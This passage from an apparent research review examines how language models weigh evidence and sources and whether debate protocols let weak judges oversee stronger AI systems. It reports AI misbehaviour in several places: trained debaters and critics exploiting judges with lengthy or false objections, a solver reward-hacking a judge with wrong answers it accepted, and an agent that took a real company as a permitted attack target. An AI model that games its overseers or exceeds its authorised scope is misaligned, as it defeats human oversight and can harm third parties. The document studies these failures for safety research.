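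Models sided with a passage more often when it began with "The following text is about the question", followed by the question itself, although this added no evidence. Adding scientific references or rewriting the passage in a neutral tone didn't make it more persuasive and sometimes made it less so. Among unedited passages, similarity to the question strongly predicted which passage a model would side with, for every model except GPT-4. Ignoring references isn't always a mistake, since anyone can attach them to a weak argument, but favoring a passage because of that opening line is hard to defend.

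Those models are now old, but later work suggests that judging sources is still a weakness. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models, including GPT-5, questions with numerical answers. They then told each model that a particular news site gave some figure, and asked again. A sensible model would change its answer more for a reliable site than for an unreliable one, but the difference was small. A site's popularity affected the models' answers about twice as much as its reliability, though neither had much effect. Newer and larger models were better at responding to claims that brought them closer to the truth, but no better at favouring reliable sources. Simple instructions, such as to rate the source's reliability first, helped somewhat.

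Models distinguish between broad types of source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models contradictory claims about fictional people, places and organisations. The models generally preferred claims from governments and newspapers to those from individuals and social media users. But repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse this preference, even though repetition adds no evidence. Further training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

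Some models also make poor use of a source's reliability when the prompt states it. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), models received wrong suggestions from a source that the prompt described as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Gemma followed 1.3% of the suggestions at the lowest level and 58.6% at the highest. This is reasonable, because a source that is usually right deserves some trust even when it is wrong. Qwen3-32B, however, followed about a quarter of the suggestions at every level. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), Gemma and Qwen models moved towards a suggested multiple-choice answer even when the prompt said that its source was right 0% of the time, which is a reason to rule that answer out.

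The best evidence about current models comes from biology. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models hypotheses, such as one that a drug reduces the activity of a particular gene in a particular line of cancer cells. They asked the models to estimate the probability that each hypothesis was true, given up to 16 results from related experiments. They withheld the results of direct tests, which had supported half of the hypotheses.

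Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave supported hypotheses higher probabilities than unsupported ones about three quarters of the time. But their probabilities were no more accurate than answering 50% every time, mainly because they were too low. Low probabilities may be sensible in ordinary research, where fewer than half of such hypotheses might hold up. Instructing the models to start from 50% made their probabilities somewhat more accurate, but the models became worse at distinguishing supported hypotheses from unsupported ones.

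In the drug experiments, the models gave too much weight to summaries of a drug's effects across the whole genome, which bear only indirectly on the gene in question, and too little to results from other drugs that work by the same mechanism. Igoe and colleagues then trained a much smaller open model on hypotheses with known outcomes. One version ranked hypotheses correctly 82% of the time and gave better probabilities than either of the larger models. When they trained the small model on two fields and tested it on a third, its probabilities stayed on a sensible scale, but it lost much of its ability to tell which hypotheses were true, so the training didn't teach a general skill of judging relevance.

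### False conclusions from accurate posts

A model can also reach a false conclusion when every document it reads is accurate. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models collections of accurate social media posts about six news events. Each collection hinted at a rumour without stating it as a fact.

One collection of posts placed a police officer, Ahmed Merabet, at the scene when the *Charlie Hebdo* attack began, and later reported his death. A model concluded that he was the first victim, although the posts didn't give the order of the deaths. Another collection described a hostage siege in a Sydney café and mentioned a count of 13 people, which the model took to be the number of hostages.

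Hu and colleagues write E ⊨ h when the evidence E, taken as a whole, establishes the conclusion h. The failure they study is a model's accepting h when E ⊭ h, meaning that the evidence doesn't establish it. The models first interpreted the posts without seeing the rumour, then judged whether the posts supported it. Across 1,090 rumours, with five attempts at each, they accepted the following shares:

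| Proprietary model | Accepted | Open model | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 91.5% | DeepSeek-R1 7B | 79.2% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 85.5% | DeepSeek-R1 14B | 76.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 83.1% | Qwen2.5 14B | 71.9% |
| GPT-4o | 77.4% | DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 71.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 76.7% | Qwen2.5 7B | 67.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 72.7% | Qwen2.5 3B | 55.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.9% | | |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.4% | | |

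The newest of these models, Claude Haiku 4.5, did best, and each generation of Claude Haiku did better than the one before. The strongest current models may therefore do better still, but Hu and colleagues didn't test them.

Accepting some of the rumours is easier to defend than accepting others. The rumours include unverified claims as well as false ones. One was that the suspect in the Ottawa shooting had converted to Islam, and the posts mentioned reports of a conversion, which are reasonable evidence even if they don't prove it. Requiring evidence to *establish* a conclusion is also too strict for most everyday arguments, including the one from the bridge's inspection. The models could answer only true or false, so they couldn't say that the posts made a rumour likely but not certain. These points don't justify the conclusions about Merabet and the 13 hostages.

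Hu and colleagues also tested conclusions that models should accept. They created artificial worlds in which a program could check what the evidence established, and three small models accepted 96–100% of the established conclusions. For the real events, they used 80 true claims as controls and assembled the posts in the same way as for the rumours.

Using several copies of a model didn't solve the problem. When five copies voted, the majority accepted between 59.6% and 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. A separate judge that read the posts and all five reports accepted between 57.7% and 69.5%. The five copies had read the same posts, so their agreement was not independent confirmation. Asking two small models to reason step by step made them accept 3.1 and 6.8 percentage points more of the rumours about the *Charlie Hebdo* attack.

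Hu and colleagues compare this failure to an incident Anthropic reported in September 2026. During a cybersecurity exercise, a Claude agent inferred that a real company was part of the exercise because its name resembled the fictional target's and its systems were accessible from the exercise network. Both facts were true, but they didn't establish that the agent had permission to attack the company.

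### When the evidence is false

Fabricated evidence is a different problem. *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked seven models to rate false claims from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe), with and without invented supporting evidence such as expert statements and leaked reports. The evidence raised ratings by 93.0% on average. For the subtlest claims, GPT-5's average rating rose from 1.94 to 3.91.

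This doesn't necessarily show bad reasoning. Human experts found 89.5% of the fabricated evidence credible, so the models were like the library witness who has heard Tom Grabit's mother and doesn't know she lies. The models that read Hu and colleagues' posts, by contrast, had accurate evidence but drew conclusions that went beyond it.

Fact-checkers could in principle expose fabricated evidence by checking each statement, for instance by asking an expert whether they said the words attributed to them. But the evidence in *The Facade of Truth* was deliberately hard to disprove, so the researchers had another model look for signs of deceptive intent and issue a warning, which reduced the shift in belief.

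Checking is more promising when accurate sources are available, but models don't always do it. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) had GPT-5 answer questions by searching an invented web. GPT-5 got 65.1% right normally but only 18.2% when they placed one false article at the top of its first search results. Several other articles supported the correct answer and GPT-5 could keep searching, but the agents in this experiment rarely searched more when sources disagreed.

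### Why checking each sentence isn't enough

Fact-checking each post about Merabet would find nothing to correct, because the error is in the link between them. Checking a debater's quotations for accuracy has the same limitation.

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) measured this problem using summaries that present true events in a misleading order. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with John. If a summary mentions the outing first, it seems to have provoked the violence. One model scored 50.45 at telling accurate summaries from misleading ones when it checked one fact at a time, and 64.23 when it judged the whole text. Guessing scores 50. A new method that also checked the order of events did over 8% better than earlier methods that check a text piece by piece.

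Order is only one kind of link between facts, so a reader or a model has to consider others too. For example, several accurate posts about delayed flights, crowded terminals and stranded passengers can together suggest that an airport has closed.

- **What do the posts establish together?** They establish serious disruption, but an open airport can have that too. An official closure notice would settle the matter.
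- **What might the posts leave out?** A flight that has just departed would count strongly against a closure.
- **Would we expect the same posts if the airport were open?** Suppose there is a 10% chance that it has closed, and such posts are 90% likely if it has and 30% likely if it hasn't. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the probability of a closure rises only to 25%. It rises even less if someone who wanted us to believe in a closure picked the posts.

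Hu and colleagues tested a monitor based on a narrow version of the first question. It uses a model to label whether each post would establish the claim by itself. If the posts promote a claim but none establishes it, the monitor sends a warning to the model judging the claim. The researchers also added "uncertain" to the possible answers. Four open models improved by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points on 158 rumours and the 80 true claims, and by 5.6 to 13.7 points on a version with fictional names and newly written posts.

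These gains are less impressive than they sound. A model counted as correct if it accepted a true claim or declined to accept a rumour, so one that never accepted anything would have scored 66.4% (158 out of 238). With the monitor, the four models scored between 68.3% and 76.8% on the version with fictional names, and each scored lower on the original version. The monitor found a post that directly established the claim for 6.3% of the rumours but only 38.8% of the true claims, so it probably also warned the models about many true claims. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the warning and how much from the new answer option.

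The monitor examines posts one at a time, so it can't recognise a conclusion that several posts establish together, such as a plane's rapid descent calculated from two altitude readings. Hu and colleagues propose a version that would identify the premises a conclusion needs, trace each one to a post and check the steps from the premises to the conclusion.

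## Does debate work when the judge weighs objections badly?

A debate judge, like a model reading selected posts, can be given statements that are all accurate but support a false conclusion. In a debate, though, an opponent has a reason to point out what those statements leave out. Researchers have tested how much this helps, first with people arguing about short stories and later with models trained to win debates.

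### Debates about a hidden story

The best-known experiments use questions about science-fiction stories. Two debaters read the story and argue for different answers. The judge sees the question, both answers and the arguments, but not the story. The software marks any quotation that matches the text exactly, to stop debaters from making up parts of the plot. The judge can trust that the marked words are in the story, but not that they are relevant to the answer.

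Suppose two debaters are arguing about why a captain abandoned his ship, and one quotes a genuine line saying that he never trusted its engines. If the crew replaced the engines before the voyage, the quotation is poor evidence that he left because of them. The other debater has to find the passage about the new engines, and the judge has to see that it weakens that evidence.

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tested one-turn and two-turn debates with human debaters and judges. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports that these debates did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy.

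Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had more success with longer debates and skilled debaters. Their 19 participants included 12 students from New York University's debate team. Debaters could write 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be quotations, and the judge could ask questions and decide when to stop. For comparison, other judges questioned a single consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half of the time. The researchers also ran both formats with GPT-4 in place of the human experts. The judges, who were always people, reached these accuracies:

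| Who argued | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

Only the difference between human debate and human consultancy was statistically significant. Judges did well with GPT-4 as a consultant partly because it argued poorly for wrong answers. They were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. When human consultants argued for the wrong answer, judges were right only 60% of the time.

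Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) then got good results with model debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model picked the most persuasive one.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

More persuasive debaters made the model judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. Extra persuasive skill helped debaters more when they were defending the right answer, but it helped consultants more when they were defending the wrong one.

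### Finding evidence or weighing it?

An opponent can help even a judge who knows nothing about the story. Suppose half of a debater's quotations are misleading out of context, and the opponent would expose a misleading one 80% of the time. If the opponent has no answer to a quotation, the chance that it is fair rises from 50% to 83%. For a consultant's quotation, the chance stays at 50% because there is no opponent to challenge it. Michael and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why human consultants left judges less accurate than debaters did, despite quoting more of the story per round.

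The calculation assumes that the judge can recognise when an opponent has no answer, but a dishonest opponent will usually say something anyway. If the judge can't tell a passage that exposes a quotation as misleading from one that only seems to, the judge learns nothing from the opponent's reply and the chance goes back to 50%.

The story experiments don't show that judges can weigh objections well. When Khan and colleagues varied what a model judge saw, the judge did best with the debaters' quotations alone, worse with quotations and arguments, and worst with arguments alone. The debaters' explanations of why their quotations mattered therefore helped the wrong side more than the right one. More rounds didn't help either. Model judges did best after one or two rounds, even though the first contained no replies because both debaters wrote at the same time. GPT-3.5 Turbo got significantly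 worse after the second round.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that pointing out flaws in an opponent's argument may bring no advantage on this task. Much of debate's lead over consultancy could come from always having someone who has read the story look for evidence for the right answer, which half of the consultancies lack.

The judges' mistakes point both ways. Michael and colleagues examined the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, of which there were about two dozen, and often found more than one cause:

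- In 46%, the honest debater failed to use important evidence.
- In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater.
- In 29%, the dishonest debater played on a false intuition of the judge's.
- In 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before either side could reply.

Khan and colleagues read the cases their human judges got wrong. They blamed most of the errors in debates on weak arguments from the honest side, usually badly chosen quotations, which is a failure to find or present evidence. Two other causes were failures to weigh the evidence. Another was stopping early, a procedural mistake that a rule requiring a second round would fix. In the consultancies that went wrong, the most common problem, at 52%, was that the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

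### When the judge can see everything

If debate helps mainly by revealing evidence the judge cannot see, it should help less when nothing is hidden. Kenton and colleagues tested this in 2024 with nine sets of questions. Three sets came with an article that only the debaters could read. The others included mathematics, logic and science questions that the judge could in principle answer alone. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater, and four models were judges.

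With a hidden article, debate beat unaided guessing for every judge except the weakest. Handing the judge the article worked better still. On the text questions with nothing hidden, the results depended on the judge:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Worse |

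Debate beat consultancy on these questions, but consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant is made to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore also looked at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, which was right 84% of the time. Judges mostly accepted its answer, whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against the chosen answer, judges caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones. Overall, the strongest judge was about as accurate with debate as with consultancy, and the weaker judges were less accurate with debate.

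A judge who assesses most objections correctly can still do worse than one who ignores them all. Suppose 84 of 100 answers are right, 16 are wrong, and an opponent objects to every one. A judge who accepts 80% of the sound objections and 20% of the unsound ones will catch about 13 wrong answers but reject about 17 right ones. That judge is correct about 80% of the answers, while one who ignored every objection would be correct about 84%. The more reliable the answers are, the better the judge has to be at resisting bad objections. Kenton and colleagues nevertheless put more weight on catching wrong answers, because a judge who always accepts the answer would reinforce a model's mistakes if the verdicts were used to train it.

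The most direct evidence about weighing objections comes from 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro misjudged. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge made a logical error. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the winner's argument, but the judge failed to act on it. The other 12 were about common misconceptions, and the causes were more varied. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater exploited a convenient reading. In two, the dishonest debater got the judge to focus on only part of the question. These counts don't measure how often such errors occur, because the researchers looked only at failures, but the cases show that supplying the right objection is not always enough.

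Newer models seem to do better. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, tested debate on code, logic and mathematics and found that it improves on consultancy once the weak judge is above a certain level of capability. In one of the pairs above that level, Claude Opus 4.6 debated and Opus 4.5 judged.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Almost all of Michael and colleagues' judges began close to 50–50 because they had no views about a story they hadn't read. Real supervisors often have views already. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied judges with existing views in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They used 100 pairs of statements about science and technology, each with one true and one false statement. The researchers wrote the statements from specialist sources and did not have experts check them.

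One pair concerns American policy in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, constraining an existing market. The false one is that it funded exploratory research into such flights and then decided they weren't viable. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three rounds of up to 100 words per turn. The debater defending the false statement also had to maintain that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. In the first round of one debate, that debater argued that a government can't ban something that doesn't functionally exist, while its opponent cited Concorde. The argument would be a good objection to the true statement if its premise were correct. The debates had no verified quotations, and the researchers told participants not to look anything up, so judges had to rely on what they knew and what sounded plausible.

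The study collected 507 human judgments over five conditions, but its main comparison uses 172 of them. Each participant chose a statement, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. The last two columns follow from the published percentages:

| | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
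| Consultancy (80 people) | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 of 39 | 18 of 41 |

The rise after debate was significant and the small fall after consultancy was not. After debates, people corrected 35% of their wrong answers and abandoned only 11% of their right ones, so they were responding to something in the debates that favoured the truth. Becoming unsure and answering at random could also have raised the debate group's accuracy, which started below the 50% expected from guessing, but it would have overturned right and wrong answers at the same rate. After consultancies the two rates were 41% and 44%, as we would expect if people mostly believed whatever the consultant told them. The consultancy group's average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

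The size of the benefit is less certain. Participants in two other conditions read the same kind of debate before discussing it in a group, and their accuracy after reading rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%. Neither rise was significant by itself. Across all three conditions, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, so ten percentage points is a better estimate than sixteen. The group discussions made little difference. When the researchers grouped existing judgments in threes and took the majority verdict, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%.

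Most of the main debate group's improvement came from people who began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft don't exist. Their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, while accuracy among the rest rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Many of those who began with a false belief may simply have learned a fact. Someone who had never heard of Concorde doesn't need much skill at weighing objections to change their answer after reading about its commercial service.

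### Models that knew the answer already

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to model judges, whose results were mixed:

| Judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Of these changes, only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline were significant. Claude Sonnet 4's decline was close to significant (p = 0.068), and the model also lost about eight points after consultancy.

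The humans and weaker models contrasted in the paper's title started at very different levels of accuracy. Before reading anything, the larger models were right 85–93% of the time, probably because the facts were in their training data. Even after its accuracy fell, Claude Sonnet 4 was far more accurate than people were after theirs rose. A judge who starts out mostly right has few errors to correct and many right answers to lose. The human results therefore mainly measure how much people learned from the debate, while the model results measure how well the models avoided being talked out of what they knew. Gemma 3 4B did this badly and ended slightly below chance.

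The researchers gave model judges false beliefs by writing them into the judges' instructions. Debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers told the models to answer from the assigned perspective but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept its false belief may have judged the objections badly or may just have stayed in character.

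Panels of models added another problem, because judges seemed to respond partly to how many others disagreed with them. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who disagreed with the other two after the debate changed its answer during discussion 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. Judges in the minority changed their answers whether or not they were right. Panels of seven with different models and personas did benefit from discussion, improving from 58.3% to 64.3%.

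### Training debaters to win

In most of these experiments, researchers only prompted models to debate. The original proposal, by Irving, Christiano and Amodei in 2018, was to train models by having them debate and rewarding the winner. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, telling the truth should be the winning strategy, and theorists have worked out rules under which even a very limited judge could supervise complex tasks. But training also rewards anything else that sways the judge.

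*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first increase in judges' accuracy from training debaters, after an earlier attempt had found no significant one. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, asked instead whether debate could make a model better at its task. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that never changed. In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution and earned a reward if the judge believed the answer. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, who earned a reward when the judge rejected the answer. The judge never saw the true answers, but the researchers used them to measure accuracy:

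| What determined the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Comparison with the true answer | 77.3% |

The difference of two points matters less than what happened after accuracy peaked. Accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic, but without one the model learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Stable accuracy is valuable because developers can't tell when to stop training on tasks where nobody knows the true answers.

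The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this, but also stopped critics from explaining subtle errors fully. Even with the limit, critics often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, including those told to confirm correct solutions. Some of their objections identified real gaps, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, which rarely persuaded the judge. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, critics relied more on false claims and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply to the critique helped the weakened judge, though it had made no difference to the stronger one.

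Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, which used an easier set of mathematics problems. The solver in that experiment also became more accurate, even as the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Both can happen at once because the solver's incentive to be right depends on how much more often the judge accepts right answers than wrong ones. If the judge accepts 40% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, it rejects most right answers, but a right answer is still four times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one. A judge this bad at resisting objections might be good enough for training, but its individual verdicts would be nearly useless to someone deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

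The scoring in these experiments also makes undercutting defeaters awkward to handle. The judge has to decide whether the final answer is correct, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. If the critic shows that a step is missing, the solution no longer supports its answer, but the answer may still be right. The judge can't suspend judgment, so it has to work out the answer itself, which a weak judge struggles to do. If it instead rejects the answer because it accepts the objection, it treats an undercutting defeater as a rebutting one.

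Another experiment nearly separates the critic's ability to identify the right verdict from its ability to convince the judge. The researchers showed the critic fixed solutions and rewarded it, using the true answers, for saying whether each was correct. It learned to do this accurately, but when they then rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts too noisy, but the critic may also have been bad at explaining its own verdicts. To find out which, they could give several judges the same mix of sound and unsound critiques and compare how often each judge accepts the sound ones and the unsound ones.

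## Can the rules of a debate reduce what the judge must weigh?

In the mathematics experiment, a 150-word limit was enough to stop critics from winning by writing more. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters trained with current methods will exploit the judge unless some rule restricts them. More ambitious rules are meant to shrink the disputed question until even a weak judge can answer it.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

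In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that debaters follow a single line of argument instead of covering everything relevant. In their example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A debater who changes the subject, for instance by switching to Hawaii, loses. The debate ends when one side has no reply left that could change the judge's mind, so the judge doesn't have to weigh matters outside that line of argument, such as which place has better beaches.

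Counting primes shows how far this can shrink a task. Suppose Alice says that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. She has to give a count for each half of the range, and Bob picks the half he disputes. They then repeat this with the smaller range:

| Range | Alice's counts for the two halves | True counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
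| 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge only has to check Alice's additions and notice that 15 is not prime. A range of a billion numbers would take about 30 rounds.

Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this. They represent the judge as a quick calculation, H, that accepts or rejects a finished debate about a question q. Alice can win if

there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) accepts,

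where she makes the even-numbered statements and Bob makes the odd-numbered ones. With perfect debaters, such a judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof gives the debaters unlimited computing power and assumes that the judge never makes a mistake in applying H.

In the prime example, addition connects 15 to the total, but in most arguments somebody has to judge whether the final step matters to the conclusion. A debate about the bridge might narrow from the faulty gauge to the recalibration and then to the certificate, until the judge only has to compare two serial numbers. The comparison takes seconds, but its result matters only if the inspector relied on the gauge. Likewise, the judge could confirm that the other bridge closed without seeing that the closure is irrelevant.

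To keep debates short, Irving and colleagues let a debater win by refuting just one of the opponent's arguments. This is risky when the arguments are independent. If Alice cites both an inspection and a load test, the faulty gauge defeats only the inspection. Irving and colleagues suggest that when a conclusion rests on several pieces of weak evidence, debaters should state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak piece only if the debater overstated their confidence in it. One debater could also summarise how the evidence combines and let the other challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly if the considerations add up like numbers, but they aren't sure that it works in general.

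They would also reward a debater who admits ignorance and shows that the admission is justified. A judge could then respond to an undercutting defeater without deciding whether the conclusion is true.

In a small experiment in the same paper, one rule made an honest debater much more likely to win. The judge was an image classifier that saw only four pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it identified 48.2% of the digits. An honest debater and a liar then took turns choosing the pixels. The honest debater won 59.7% of the time when any wrong digit counted as a win for the liar, and 85.2% when the liar had to name one wrong digit in advance. Part of this improvement is automatic, because naming a digit left the judge two options instead of ten.

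### A flaw that nobody can find

Bob could refute Alice's count because he could count the primes himself. In 2020, Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a debater knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains the problem with another example about primes.

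Alice claims that a huge number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number has factors, but the test doesn't reveal them, and no known method can find them quickly if they are large enough. Alice divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and says that each range contains no factor. Bob knows that one of these ten claims is false, but not which one, and he has to choose one to dispute. If he chooses wrongly, Alice is left defending a true claim and wins. If he has to guess in three such rounds, he has a one-in-a-thousand chance of choosing the false claim every time.

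So Bob has an excellent reason to reject the conclusion but no specific objection that defeats any step. The judge can't accept "There is a mistake somewhere", because Bob could say the same about any sound argument of that length.

A debate can avoid the problem by requiring the debaters to write out the whole argument. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which the honest side needs only a manageable amount of computation, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially more. But the complete argument has to be in a form that people could check. For a large program, this would mean documenting how and why every part works, which loses much of the benefit of focusing on one dispute.

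### Doubting an argument without finding the flaw

Prover-estimator debate lets Bob express doubt about the steps without saying which one is wrong. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, only assigns probabilities:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns an initial reward if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's probability.
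2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The system randomly draws a set of answers from Bob's probabilities, and an agreed rule works out what they imply for the original claim. Alice gains if this differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction. Bob's score is the opposite of hers.
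5. Alice chooses one sub-claim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
6. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the random draw.

Suppose Alice presents her ten claims about factors. Bob says that each is 90% likely to be true and that exactly one is false, which fits his view that the number isn't prime. Alice picks a claim and says that 90% is too low. If the judge can check it directly, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Her average gain is zero, so Bob has resisted the argument by stating his uncertainty accurately.

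Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't exploit on average. He needs more computation than Alice, and the bound on how much more he needs grows roughly eightfold with each extra sub-claim in a round, so Alice must break her claims into only a few parts at a time. The stakes grow each round so that an honest Alice can later recover what she loses if Bob lies early on.

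But Bob could use the same strategy against a sound argument. If a proof has 100 necessary steps, he can say that each is 99% likely to be right and that exactly one is wrong. An honest Alice is sure to win only if her breakdown is stable, meaning that small doubts about the sub-claims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. A breakdown is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε probability of changing.

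For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug say that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. Overturning this would require flaws in a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ is 4. For the 100-step proof, ρ is 100. If Alice can find only unstable breakdowns, the protocol rejects her argument even if it is correct. (The original 2025 preprint defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in its main theorem. A July 2026 revision fixes this.)

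The judge has to judge the last sub-claim correctly, but never has to estimate how likely the other steps are. The agreed rule in step 4 determines how the sub-claims bear on the conclusion, so the protocol depends on that rule being right.

### Arguments that one mistake could overturn

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, achieve the same thing with a simpler protocol, released in October. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob can win immediately by showing that the breakdown is too sensitive, meaning its ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument, and Alice breaks that one down. The judge checks the sub-claim they end up with.

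Suppose Alice says that 66 out of 99 papers support a modelling assumption, when most do not. At least 17 of the 66 must then fail to support it, so a random pick from the 66 has about a one-in-four chance of landing on a false claim. If she instead says that exactly 50 papers support the assumption, Bob can win by pointing out that a single error would overturn the majority and that he might have only a 1-in-50 chance of finding it.

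With three levels of sub-claims and a one-in-four chance of success at each, a single debate has about a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie. Running about 300 debates would raise that chance to 99%. Checking everything instead would mean judging nearly a million final claims if each breakdown had 99 parts.

This protocol has stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. It works for each individual question, not just on average over many questions. Each debater's best strategy is to be honest whatever the other does, whereas in prover-estimator debate Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol limited to questioning the judge, without using knowledge of how the judge reaches an answer, needs at least roughly as many questions as theirs.

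Bob doesn't have to know which papers are bad, but the judge has to tell whether a breakdown is valid, meaning that correct answers to the sub-claims would give the correct answer to the main claim. Suppose Alice argues that a bridge is unsafe because most bridges of the same design have closed at some point, and lists 99 of them. Her argument could be very stable, since a few mistaken reports wouldn't change the majority, and every report could be true. But the argument is still worthless if the bridges closed for repainting. The protocol will reject it only if the judge sees that these closures aren't evidence that the bridge is unsafe.

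### Judges with blind spots

Even a valid breakdown is no use if the judge gets the final question wrong. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists reasons people might make systematic errors, including limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots. Random errors tend to average out over many debates, but a debater can exploit systematic ones. Suppose a debate could end on any of 1,000 questions, and the judge always gets the same ten wrong. If the rules choose the question at random, the judge will be wrong 1% of the time, but a debater who can steer the debate to one of those ten will fool the judge every time.

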